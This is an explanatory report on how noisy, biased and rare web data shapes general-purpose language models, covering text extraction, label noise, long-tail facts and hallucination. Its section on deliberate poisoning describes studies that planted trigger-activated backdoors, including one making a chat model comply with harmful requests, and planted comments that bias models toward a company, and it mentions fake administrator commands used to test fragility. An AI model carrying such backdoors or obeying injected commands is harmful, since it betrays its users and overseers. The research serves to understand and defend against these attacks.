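# Learning from messy real-world data: bias and fragility in general-purpose AI

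## What messy data, bias and fragility mean

General-purpose AI systems, such as the language models behind chatbots, learn most of what they can do from data that was not made for teaching them: web pages, images, video, recordings and, increasingly, the results of their own actions. Developers use this data because there is so much of it, but it contains errors, covers some subjects and people far more than others, and has no labels marking what is true or useful. In this report, *bias* means a systematic gap between what a system does and a stated target. *Fragility* means a large loss of performance after a change that should not matter, or that the system was expected to handle. People arguing about AI often switch between these definitions and looser everyday ones.

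### From web page to trained model

A page on Bulbapedia, an online encyclopedia of the Pokémon games, has a table of the moves that one creature can learn. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, stores a copy of the page. Many training datasets start from the archives of Common Crawl, a foundation that releases a new crawl almost every month. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the month's crawl contains 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, a host being roughly one website.

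The stored copy is HTML, the code a browser uses to display the page. A text extractor then removes menus, hidden elements and styling and keeps the text. The August pages take up 84.78 tebibytes (a little over a trillion bytes each) when compressed, and the compressed text that Common Crawl itself extracts from them takes up 5.84 tebibytes, about 7% as much. Developers then remove duplicates and use quality filters, which are rules or classifiers, to select the documents to keep.

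If the Pokémon page is kept, it is used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. For example, the penalty is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The loss is the average of these penalties, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers step by step to lower it.

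That average runs over the training distribution: the source, with its particular frequencies, from which the training examples in effect come. If text of kind 1 makes up a share *w*₁ of the tokens and the model's mean penalty on it is *L*₁, and so on for the other kinds, then

*L* = *w*₁*L*₁ + *w*₂*L*₂ + *w*₃*L*₃ + …

Suppose that tables make up 0.1% of the tokens in the training data. Halving the average penalty on table tokens from 4 to 2 lowers the average loss over all tokens by 0.002, about as much as lowering the penalty on every other token by 0.002. How much each kind of text counts therefore depends on how often it appears in the data, whether or not anyone would have chosen those weights. The loss also compares predictions only with the text in the data, so if that text is false or garbled, a model gets the lowest penalty by predicting the false or garbled version.

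A pretrained model continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training shapes its behaviour with chosen examples, ratings or rewards. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists three methods used for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example answers. Direct preference optimization makes the better answer of a pair more probable relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct, decides the reward. For the 7-billion-parameter version of the successor, Olmo 3, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining and 45 billion for post-training, a ratio of about 130 to one. The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), also describes a stage between the two, called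 midtraining, with a mix of 100 billion tokens that they picked for quality. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo recipe except for its reinforcement learning, used 2.1 million example answers and 150,000 preference pairs.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that many people whose web data is used in pretraining do not know it, and that the outlook of the annotators who rank answers influences what the model learns to favour. Pretraining is the largest stage, and because nobody can read six trillion tokens, automatic tools make nearly all the decisions about its data.

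### Diverse, noisy, unstructured

Descriptions of web data tend to run these three words together. They name separate properties, and data can have any one of them alone.

Data is diverse when it comes from many sources, subjects or circumstances. A carefully checked table of every country's climate, with one row per country, is diverse but neither noisy nor unstructured. Data is noisy when it contains errors or material irrelevant to what the system should learn. Ten thousand readings from an imprecise thermometer in a room at constant temperature are noisy, but they fit neatly into a table and differ only because of the instrument. Data is unstructured when no fixed fields mark what each part is. A single court's proofread judgments on one type of dispute contain few errors and little variety, but they are unstructured because a reader has to find the winner and the sum awarded in the prose.

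The web has all three properties. Its lack of structure is a problem even for language models, which are built to handle running text. HTML marks how a page should look and only loosely what its parts are for, so whoever builds the dataset has to decide what counts as the text.

In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of extractor matters. The team, from Apple, Stanford and the University of Washington, ran three widely used extractors on the same crawled pages, then put each output through the same filtering and deduplication. jusText cuts a page into blocks and classifies each as main content or clutter by its length, link density and share of very common words. Trafilatura uses broader rules designed to keep lists, tables and comments as well. Resiliparse applies simple, fast rules to the HTML tags. Of the pages that survived filtering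 and deduplication with at least one extractor, only 39% survived with more than one.

The filter works on extracted text, so the same page can pass in one version and fail in another. Some of the disagreement may come from deduplication instead, because separate runs can keep different pages from a set of near-copies. Li and colleagues checked this by deduplicating the combined collection again, which removed only 7–8% of its tokens. Pooling the three outputs yielded up to 71% more tokens than the original single-extractor dataset, or 58% after the second deduplication, with no loss on standard language tests. The extractors also scored about the same on those tests. Over three runs of a small model, resiliparse averaged 28.3 and trafilatura 28.6, a difference well within the variation between runs. A developer who looked only at such scores would have had no reason to think that the choice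 of extractor mattered.

The choice of extraction tool mattered a good deal for tables and code. The Decoder's *Current language model training leaves large parts of the internet on the table* gives a Pokémon page as an example: resiliparse largely preserves its table of moves, trafilatura loses part of the cell contents, and jusText usually deletes such tables altogether. Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on mixtures in which a fifth of the text came from pages with data tables, and tested them with questions about tables. The resiliparse version scored 11.9, trafilatura 3.7 and jusText 1.6; a model with no special table pages, but twice the training, scored 1.1. For code, they added code-rich pages to the last phase of a model's training. The model scored 25.0 on a programming test with resiliparse, 21.4 with jusText and 22.5 with none of those pages, so adding badly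 extracted pages was worse than adding none. The code result is less certain than the table result, where a tenfold difference in the amount learned is harder to put down to chance. The gaps for code are small, the team could not fully measure variation between runs at this size, and when they trained from scratch, leaving the code pages out beat all three versions.

### Bias

Varoquaux, in a column first published in the French newspaper *Les Echos*, defines bias in data as a gap between the available data and the desired behaviour, and concludes that unbiased data does not exist. By this definition, a dataset without tables is hardly biased for a model that will write letters, but it is biased for one that will answer questions about company accounts. He gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when models that predicted the length of hospital stays learned from completed stays.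 Because the epidemic had only just begun, the patients who had already gone home were the mild cases, while the seriously ill were still in hospital. The predictions would therefore be consistently too short even if every record was correct.

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, make the same point with a self-driving car that learns only from Pittsburgh and picks up the city's driving customs. Its data is badly biased relative to driving in the United States, even though it may have no statistical bias relative to driving in Pittsburgh. They define bias generally as "deviation from a standard". Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, object that this is too broad, because it would make every crime a bias for deviating from the standard of legal behaviour. They prefer to define bias as the violation of a relevant symmetry, for instance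 between a model and the thing it represents, or between the treatment of two groups. The word "systematic" in the definition used here narrows the term in much the same way, by excluding one-off errors, such as an athlete missing a target on a bad day, but including consistent ones, such as a stopwatch that always runs slow.

Bias can mean a consistent error in one direction in data or predictions, which is the statistical sense, or a systematic gap between groups of people, which is the social sense. *Conservative AI and social inequality (2020)* observes that societal bias includes injustices that an algorithm can reproduce accurately. If employers underpay women, a model that predicts salaries correctly has no statistical bias, but it fails the target of equal pay for equal qualifications because it reproduces the underpayment. Correcting social bias may therefore require introducing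 statistical bias. Danks and London describe a health-care model whose predictions will influence who receives care. Its developers might deliberately train it on data that departs from present facts, to avoid perpetuating an unfair distribution. Whether they should is a question about values that the data can't settle.

### Fragility

A model can perform poorly without being fragile. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) measures fragility by comparing each model with itself. She alters mathematics problems by increasing degrees and records the "collapse point", the first degree at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's score on the unaltered problems. Suppose one model scores 50% on clean questions and 48% on questions with typing errors, while another scores 95% and 70%. The second model is more accurate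 in both conditions, but it is the fragile one because 70% is below its threshold of 76%.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, separate the two properties in another way. They put each question to a model in many harmless variants and split the variance of the results (right = 1, wrong = 0) into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

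Brittleness is the share of the variance in a model's correctness that lies within questions, across different wordings of the same question. Consider two models that are each right 60% of the time, which gives both a total variance of 0.24. One always answers the same 60% of questions correctly, however they are worded, so all its variance lies between questions and its brittleness is 0. The other answers every question correctly in 60% of its wordings, which puts all the variance within questions and gives a brittleness of 1. Real models fall in between, with scores of up to about half. That figure is an upper limit on the effect of wording, because the team ran each variant once and could not separate that effect from randomness in the model's output.

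How much a model's score drops depends as much on the kind of change to the prompt as on the model. Paraphrasing the question did not lower the average score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, across six multiple-choice tests, but stray characters or blanks around the prompt lowered it by 21.6% in the worst variant. Typing errors and similar damage to words lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.5% and that of GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, by 9.3%. Both are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

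Fragility, like bias, depends on a prior decision, here about which changes should make no difference. Typing errors clearly should make none. Golsefid also appends conflicting instructions to her problems, ranging from mild suggestions to fake administrator commands. The performance of all four models she tested collapsed, but arguably a model that obeys an instruction to disregard the problem has done what the user asked. Some changes should also change the answer. When she rewrote problems to rest on an impossible premise, the models should have flagged the impossibility, but they mostly calculated an answer anyway.

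### Two test cases

Suppose that a model answers 95% of questions correctly for most users and 50% for speakers of one dialect, who make up 2% of the total. Its overall accuracy is 94.1%. The model has no bias if the target is 94% accuracy on average, but it has a social bias if the target is equal accuracy for all speakers, because the 45-point gap always falls on the same people. The model may also be fragile: it is fragile if it answers a question correctly in the standard language but incorrectly when someone rewrites the question in the dialect, since that change of wording should not matter. The test for bias compares groups of people and the test for fragility compares two versions of one question, and a single defect can make a model fail both.

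A model that is right 60% of the time for every group has no social bias by the standard of equal accuracy, and it is not fragile if typing errors and rewording leave its accuracy at 60%. If its errors scatter in all directions, it is just inaccurate. If it underestimates everyone's hospital stay by a third, it has a statistical bias that treats all groups alike. Equal error rates can also conceal unequal treatment. A lending model might err on 40% of applicants in each of two groups by refusing sound borrowers in one and approving unsound borrowers in the other. Waters and Honenberger note that violating at least one standard of equal treatment is in many cases mathematically inevitable. Calling a model "unbiased" is therefore not very informative without naming the standard.

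### Narrow and general-purpose systems

A narrow system is a model that developers train and use for one specified task, such as predicting the length of hospital stays. They can state the target before they collect data, then check the data against it. A general-purpose system is one model that people use for many tasks, most of which nobody specified when it was trained. Ziems and colleagues list some of the users: students who want homework help, professionals drafting reports, people in distress looking for support, and non-native speakers with a text to translate. One training distribution has to serve them all, and many of the targets someone might use to judge the model biased or fragile come up only after training.

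How much bias and fragility do the errors, gaps and skews in messy data cause in general-purpose systems? What reduces these problems, and does generality itself make them worse?

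## Noise that averages out and errors that are learned

The harm from errors in training data depends less on their number than on whether they go in the same direction. Random errors are unrelated to the content, as when an annotator's finger slips, which happens as often on one kind of example as on another. These errors go in different directions and tend to cancel out over many examples. Systematic errors recur in the same direction for the same kind of content, as when text-recognition software reads every "rn" as "m" and turns "modern" into "modem". More data of the same sort reduces the effect of random errors but not of systematic ones.

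The effect of bad data also depends on which part of an example is wrong. Some bad data consists of odd inputs, such as a page of garbled characters unlike anything a user will type. Other bad data pairs an ordinary input with a wrong answer. If many pages give Copenhagen as the capital of France, a model trained on them learns a false answer to a question that people do ask, even if the pages are well spelled, grammatical and on topic.

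### What random error costs

Suppose that a model learns to tell favourable product reviews (+1) from unfavourable ones (−1), and that reviews containing the word "sturdy" are favourable 60% of the time. Their average label is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and this small surplus over zero is the signal that "sturdy" is a good sign. Now let annotators press the wrong key with probability *e*, whatever the review says. A label keeps its sign with probability 1 − *e* and reverses with probability *e*, so the average becomes

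0.2 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × *e* = 0.2 × (1 − 2*e*)

The signal shrinks to 0.08 when *e* is 0.3 and to 0.02 when *e* is 0.45. It disappears at 0.5, because each label is then as likely to be wrong as right.

The average over *n* reviews also fluctuates by chance, by roughly 1/√*n* in either direction, and the wrong key presses hardly change that. For the signal to stand out, let it be at least twice as large as the fluctuation:

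0.2 × (1 − 2*e*) = 2/√*n*, which gives *n* = 100/(1 − 2*e*)²

With perfect labels, 100 reviews are enough. With *e* = 0.3 it takes 625, and with *e* = 0.45 it takes 10,000. The multiplier 1/(1 − 2*e*)² does not depend on how strong a sign the word is or how wide a margin one requires. It is also small for moderate error rates. When one label in ten is wrong, about 1.6 times as many examples make up for the errors. Developers can therefore compensate for random error wherever more examples exist.

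### An error that more data never corrects

A model gets the lowest loss when its probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If the error rate is still 30%, but every wrong page names Copenhagen as the capital of France, training moves the model towards 70% for Paris and 30% for Copenhagen. With a billion such pages instead of a hundred, it would estimate that 30% much more precisely. If each wrong page instead named a city picked at random from a list of a thousand, every wrong city would get about 0.03%, far below the 70% for Paris.

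Whether users see the error depends on how the system turns probabilities into text. A system that always outputs the most probable answer will correctly answer "Paris". One that draws its answers in proportion to their probabilities will answer "Copenhagen" about three times in ten. If the false pages come to outnumber the true ones, the system that always outputs the most probable answer will be wrong every time.

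For a measured quantity, the expected squared error of an average over *n* records has two parts:

expected squared error = *b*² + *s*²/*n*

Here *b* is the systematic error and *s* is the random scatter of a single record. Suppose a hospital's records understate ten-day stays by three days on average, with a scatter of five days. The expected squared error is 9 + 1 = 10 with 25 records and 9.01 with 2,500. More records of the same kind would barely reduce the error further.

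### Networks that memorise noise and still average it

The derivation assumes that a model averages over its examples. A large neural network could instead memorise each example separately, including those with wrong labels, and researchers were right to worry about this. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing every label with a random one. One standard image network reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels but 9.78% on new images, where guessing gives 10%. With the true labels, the same network scored up to 89% on new images. On ImageNet, a far larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels.

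An older explanation of why networks do well on new data is that training in effect confines them to simple rules. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that a network confined in that way should have failed to fit the random labels, but networks did fit them. An inability to memorise noise therefore isn't what protects networks from it.

When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every wrong label in the training set, but their error on new images rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels instead of jumping to the level of guessing. The networks had therefore also learned the regularities that remained. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) showed that training a network first on completely random labels sometimes helped it to learn from new, correctly labelled images. Under other conditions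 it hindered learning, because the network's later layers had specialised in the random task.

In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, each corrupted label took the place of a correct one, so more noise also meant fewer correct examples. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, separated the two effects. They kept the correct examples and added more and more randomly labelled ones:

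- On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they added 100 random labels for each correct one. About 11 labels in 101 were then right, against 10.1 by pure chance, and a small network still read 91% of new digits correctly.
- On CIFAR-10, with 10 random labels for each correct one, a larger network scored 85%.
- On ImageNet, with 5 random labels for each correct one, the right class was among a network's top five guesses 70% of the time.

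The amount of data needed fits the derivation surprisingly well. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when random ones outnumbered them 10 to 1, and about 10,000 at 50 to 1. Counting the random labels too, the total rose from 22,000 examples to 510,000, a factor of about 23. The signal fell from one part in 11 to one part in 51, so the square law predicts an increase of (51/11)², or about 21 times.

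Rolnick and colleagues suggest that networks tolerate random label noise because training averages the corrections from each batch of examples. Corrections from randomly labelled examples point in all directions and roughly cancel, while those from the slightly more frequent correct labels add up. In line with this, larger batches made their networks more tolerant of noise. When they mathematically imitated an infinitely large batch, accuracy did not fall as the noise grew.

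Neural networks can learn from mostly wrong labels as long as the right label stays more common than any single wrong one. Rolnick and colleagues used 20 noisy labels for each correct one and skewed the noise towards particular wrong classes. Accuracy stayed close to its level under even noise until the most frequent wrong label became about as common as the right one. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a matching theorem for noise that favours no wrong class. With *K* classes, certain networks can reach the best possible accuracy as long as the share of wrong labels is below (*K* − 1)/*K*. That limit is 50% for two classes, as in the derivation, and 90% for ten, where the right label is exactly as common as each of the nine wrong ones. The theorem describes what happens as data grows without limit, so it doesn't guarantee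 this accuracy for a dataset of a given size.

Wrong labels do the most harm on inputs that the model has to get right. In a further experiment, Rolnick and colleagues diluted CIFAR-10 with randomly labelled examples from three sources. Wrong labels on CIFAR-10's own images did the most damage. Images from a related collection with different classes did about half as much, and images of pure static did none in any amount they tried.

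### Gibberish and junk in language models

For a language model, the next token serves as the label. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025), Ru, Xie and colleagues trained small models with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 8 billion tokens of web text. They mixed in strings of random tokens, imitating pages that a crawler has decoded wrongly, until these made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the data. The loss on clean text rose by about 0.2% at 5% noise and by about 1% at 20%. Part of this small rise occurred because the models trained on noisy data saw less clean text in the same number of training steps.

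Their explanation is that clean text and gibberish do not overlap. No ordinary passage begins with a string of random tokens, so a model can learn predictions for gibberish while barely changing its predictions for clean text.

A model with a low loss may still be damaged, so Ru and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal features and averaged the scores over four text-classification tasks. The model trained without noise scored 71.2, the one with 5% noise 71.1 and the one with 20% noise 71.3. A model whose noise came from a narrow band of the vocabulary scored only 69.8, although its loss on clean text was lower than that of the model with evenly spread noise. That gap disappeared with a slightly more complex classifier, so the evidence of hidden damage is weak.

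How fast the harm grows with the share of corrupted text is a question that Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, took up. They trained pairs of language models, one on clean text and one with a controlled share ε of its tokens corrupted, and compared their perplexity on clean text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a higher value means worse prediction. The relative increase followed a power law:

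increase ≈ *C* × ε^*a*

Standard theory predicts *a* = 2. At the best parameters for clean text, the loss is flat, like the bottom of a bowl, so a small parameter shift proportional to ε raises the loss only in proportion to ε². Halving the corruption would then cut the harm to a quarter. Halder and colleagues instead measured non-integer exponents that changed with model size and training time. They attribute this to data in which rare examples carry much of the signal. They prove that a simplified statistical model of such data behaves this way, but they present the claim that the same mechanism operates in language models as a hypothesis. Whether or not that hypothesis is correct, the measurements show that a noise test on one small model, stopped at one point in training, is a weak basis for predicting how the same noise affects a larger one.

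Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) report results in *Physics of Language Models* that look much less reassuring. They trained models on biographies of invented people, each with six facts such as birth date, university and employer. Because they had generated the facts, they could calculate how many bits of knowledge a model had stored. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) when trained on each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when trained on each fact 100 times.

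Next they made seven-eighths of the training text "junk" biographies, drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, so large that each person came up less than once on average. Training ran eight times as long, so the useful biographies still appeared as often as before. The table gives the capacity for useful facts, relative to a model trained on each fact 100 times without junk.

| Junk (7/8 of the training text) | Times the model met each useful fact | Relative capacity for useful facts |
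|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 |
| 100 million people | 100 | As low as 1/20 |
| 100 million people | 300 | About 1/3 |
| 100 million people | 600 | About 2/3 |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | About 3/4 |
| 1,000 people, endlessly repeated | 100 | 1 |
| 100 million people, with a marker on the useful text | 100 | About 1/2 |
| 100 million people, with a marker on the useful text | 300 | 1 |

Longer training recovers much of the loss, though less than it first appears from the table. A model trained without junk stores twice as much after 1,000 encounters as after 100, and compared with that higher figure, the model trained with junk still falls short by a factor of about 2.6.

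None of the junk biographies were wrong, and they were as well formed and consistent as the useful ones. They did harm only because they were useless and took up part of the training. The experiment therefore shows that irrelevant text can do harm, whereas the gibberish used by Ru and colleagues had no content to learn.

The two experiments differ in the share of junk in the training data, at most 20% against 87.5%, and in what they measured. Loss averages over all the words in a text, few of which depend on knowing a particular fact, so a model could forget many facts without much change in its loss. But these differences can't be the whole explanation, because the marker changed neither the share of junk nor the measurement and still cut the damage from twentyfold to twofold. The marker most likely helped by making the useful text recognisable. A model can recognise a string of random tokens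 almost at once, but a junk biography begins exactly like a useful one, with a name and a birth date, so the corrections it causes change the same parts of the model that have to store the useful facts. The endlessly repeated junk was harmless presumably because the model soon memorised it and then needed hardly any corrections.

Allen-Zhu and Li compare their marker to placing "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph. They argue that developers could add the domain name to every page without deciding which sites are good, because a model would learn which domains are rich in facts. That is plausible, but their marker separated useful text from junk perfectly. Real domains often contain both. A forum, for example, can have a correct answer and a wrong one on the same page.

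### Errors chosen not to cancel

Poisoning means deliberately adding harmful examples to a model's training data. An attacker can make the planted errors consistent with one another, and can tie them to a context that occurs nowhere else in the data, so that no accurate text contradicts them.

Researchers long assumed that to poison a model, an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of its training data, which for large models means an unrealistic amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 models from scratch, with sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models learned from correspondingly more text, up to 260 billion tokens. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to teach the model a backdoor, a behaviour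 that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. In this study, the behaviour was producing gibberish.

At every model size, 250 documents were enough, while 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text gave it no visible protection.

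The Copenhagen example helps explain why. More true pages about France would lower the share of false ones, because both kinds answer the same question. But clean text does not contain the trigger phrase, so adding more of it does not contradict the backdoor. Gibberish did little damage in the experiments of Ru and colleagues because a model can keep it apart from ordinary text, and the same separation prevents clean text from correcting a backdoor. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

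They found the same pattern in two other settings. In one, they continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on their share of the data, although further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. In the other, they poisoned the post-training of a finished chat model, Llama 3.1 8B, so that it complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

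The attack produced only what Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the work, describes as simple backdoors "designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the post-training that a commercial model goes through, or whether more complex behaviour, such as harmful actions by an AI agent, would take more documents. They also placed the documents in the training data themselves, so the experiment does not show whether an outsider could do so.

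Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how likely text planted in public comments on web pages is to reach the training data. They replaced existing comments in archived pages, without posting anything online, and ran the pages through a standard data pipeline. Comments appeared on 3.4% of the sampled pages. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters. Multiplied together, these give a 0.13% chance that planted text from a randomly chosen page ends up in the training data. That is small, but Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open collection whose filters they used. The estimate is generous to the attacker, since it assumes text can be planted on every page with comments.

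Graf and colleagues also trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data with small amounts of planted text that favoured one company over a rival, for example Boeing over Airbus. The trained models assigned higher probability to statements favouring that company, and the shift was about as large in bigger models as in smaller ones. Post-training on clean examples removed much of the effect, leaving about 40% of it in the smallest model and less than 15% in the model with 709 million parameters.

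These results don't show what would happen with a backdoor, because a claim about Boeing competes with everything else the training data contains about Boeing. For the same reason, the 250-document figure doesn't apply to false statements about well-known subjects. However, ordinary-looking claims are harder to remove than gibberish. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed gibberish-style poison but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims.

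### When one task's noise is another task's signal

All of these experiments depend on someone knowing which text is noise, which is often unclear for a general-purpose system. Typing errors are a good example. Suppose one person on a help forum asks how to "recieve" a file and another replies with a correct answer. A system that drafts letters could pick up bad spelling from this page, but a system that answers hurried users could learn from it to link a misspelled question to the right answer. Typing errors lowered the scores of even leading 2025 models in the tests by Romanou and colleagues, so models still have something to learn from such pages. A developer who removed them all would get cleaner spelling, but the model might cope less well with misspelled questions.

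Typing errors also follow patterns. People hit neighbouring keys and spell by ear, so "recieve" is far more common than "rzceive". A model can learn these patterns and where they occur, since misspellings are frequent in forum posts and rare in encyclopedias. Whether forum posts worsen the model's own spelling then depends on whether the text still shows what kind of page it came from, much as Allen-Zhu and Li's marker distinguished useful biographies from junk.

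Ru and colleagues extend their argument to whole languages. French text is in a sense noise to a model learning English, though it isn't an error, and they argue that one model can learn both because the two languages are separate enough. The separation is looser than with gibberish, because French and English share names, numbers and thousands of words. Allen-Zhu and Li give the serial number of a random product as an example of web text not worth learning, but that number may be the only useful thing on the page for someone looking for a spare part.

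## Rare facts, rare languages and rare situations

Random errors cancel only when there are many examples to average over, and most things in a diverse collection appear too rarely for that. If only two web pages give a village's founding year and one is wrong, a model has no majority to go by. Rarity is also a problem when every page is correct, because a model may learn too little from a few examples, or the data may contain none.

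### Why most of a diverse collection is rare

The long tail consists of the many facts, languages and situations that each appear only a few times in the data. The counts often follow Zipf's law, in which the *k*-th most mentioned subject gets a number of mentions proportional to 1/*k*. Suppose a million subjects share 100 million mentions in this way. The top subject gets about 7 million and the one in the middle of the ranking gets 14. The thousand most popular subjects get slightly more than half of all mentions, so a random page is quite likely to be about something famous, even though nearly all the subjects are obscure.

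*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that, of 215 countries and territories in the pretraining data of OLMo 2, a few, such as the United States and France, appear very often and the vast majority far less. Adding more websites does little to even this out. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents relevant to a set of quiz questions in five separately assembled text collections. The rank correlations between the collections' counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, so the collections mostly shared the same well-covered and poorly covered subjects.

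Rare subjects hardly affect the average loss, because it weights text by how often it appears. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) trained small models on biographies of invented people, with equal numbers of people appearing 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times. The people who appeared 256 times accounted for half of all the fact-bearing text, and those who appeared once for 0.2%. When they trained the same model with less precise arithmetic, which takes less computation, its loss rose by only 0.5%, but it needed 1.32 times as many exposures to a fact to recall it equally well. With the biographies mixed into web text, the loss rose by 2%, the model needed 1.52 times as many exposures, and the models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer.

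### Ten copies in ten billion documents

Suppose that one document in every billion contains a certain fact. A collection of 10 billion documents then has 10 copies of it on average. If a quality filter keeps 2.1% of the documents, without regard to this fact, the expected number of remaining copies is 10 × 0.021 = 0.21. The filter removes any one copy with probability 0.979, so the chance that at least one of ten survives is

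1 − 0.979¹⁰ ≈ 0.19

If a fact had 10,000 copies, the filter would keep about 210 of them. It treats all documents alike, but it probably deletes every copy of the rare fact and only reduces the number of copies of the common one. A fact needs about 140 copies for a 95% chance that at least one survives, and about 380 for eight to remain on average. According to Lu and Zhang's results, even eight copies would seldom be enough for a model to learn the fact, though their models were tiny and larger ones learn from fewer examples.

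The calculation assumes that the copies pass or fail independently, but in practice they may sit on similar sites and pass or fail together. If all ten copies do so, the expected number of surviving copies is still 0.21, but the chance that any survives drops to 2.1%. Real filters also remove some people's writing more than others'. Repeated training on AI output loses rare cases too.

### Estimating what the data lacks

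Nobody can list the facts missing from a collection, but the facts that appear exactly once give an estimate of how often they will matter. Take 1,000 records of people's birthdays, 200 of which concern someone whom no other record mentions. Set aside one record at random and check whether the remaining 999 include its person. They fail to do so for exactly those 200 records, so the chance that a further record from the same source concerns someone new is about 20%. This is the Good–Turing estimate:

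probability that the next item is new ≈ items seen exactly once / total observations

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used the estimate to put a lower limit on how often pretrained models make false statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to questions and to the answer "I don't know". Their reasoning concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nothing else in the data helps to predict. Text that mentions a birthday usually states a date. A pretrained model imitates such text, so it will tend to state a date even when asked about a person who is missing from its data, and a random date is wrong 364 times out of 365.

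With at least 99% probability, their theorem gives

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by the number *N* of training examples, and *m* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question (364 for birthdays). The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between how much probability the model gives to the responses it treats as likely and how often those responses occur in the data. With *s* = 0.2 and 100 million examples, the two middle terms are about 0.005 and 0.015, so the model's error rate is at least 0.18 − δ. With 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 0.9, which makes the limit negative and therefore useless.

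The theorem assumes that the training data contains no errors, that each fact has a single wording, and that questions in use come from the same distribution as those in training. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors where these assumptions fail. The theorem also assumes that answers are random and independent, and a model can make fewer errors where they are not. For example, a person's name gives some clue to their nationality, so a model can guess nationalities better than the theorem allows.

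Calibration is the easiest assumption for developers to remove. Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. Post-training can change this, and a system that answered from a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would make no false statements. The limit therefore applies to pretrained models, but not necessarily to finished assistants. Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of false answers largely on testing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", which rewards guessing.

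Controlled simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) support the theory. False output rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the model less well calibrated and, in some cases, halved its false output.

A wrong guess often follows a common pattern. In *Not All Perfect (Yet)*, Marwala gives a single anecdote that fits this theory, in which ChatGPT described his grandmother as his wife. He suggests that this happened because texts link public figures with spouses more often than with grandparents.

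### Memorising single examples

Rare situations raise a similar problem. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) treats each class of things as a mixture of many subpopulations. Pictures of buses, for instance, include whole buses, buses behind trees and buses with only one corner visible. A few of these subpopulations are common, but most are rare.

Suppose one of *n* training pictures shows a bus half hidden by scaffolding, and the other pictures do not help a model recognise it. If such views are far rarer than one in *n*, memorising the picture brings almost no benefit. If they make up about one in *n* of all pictures, they will recur in use often enough to be worth getting right. The model can't tell from a single example which is the case, so if it ignores all one-off examples, it also loses the useful ones.

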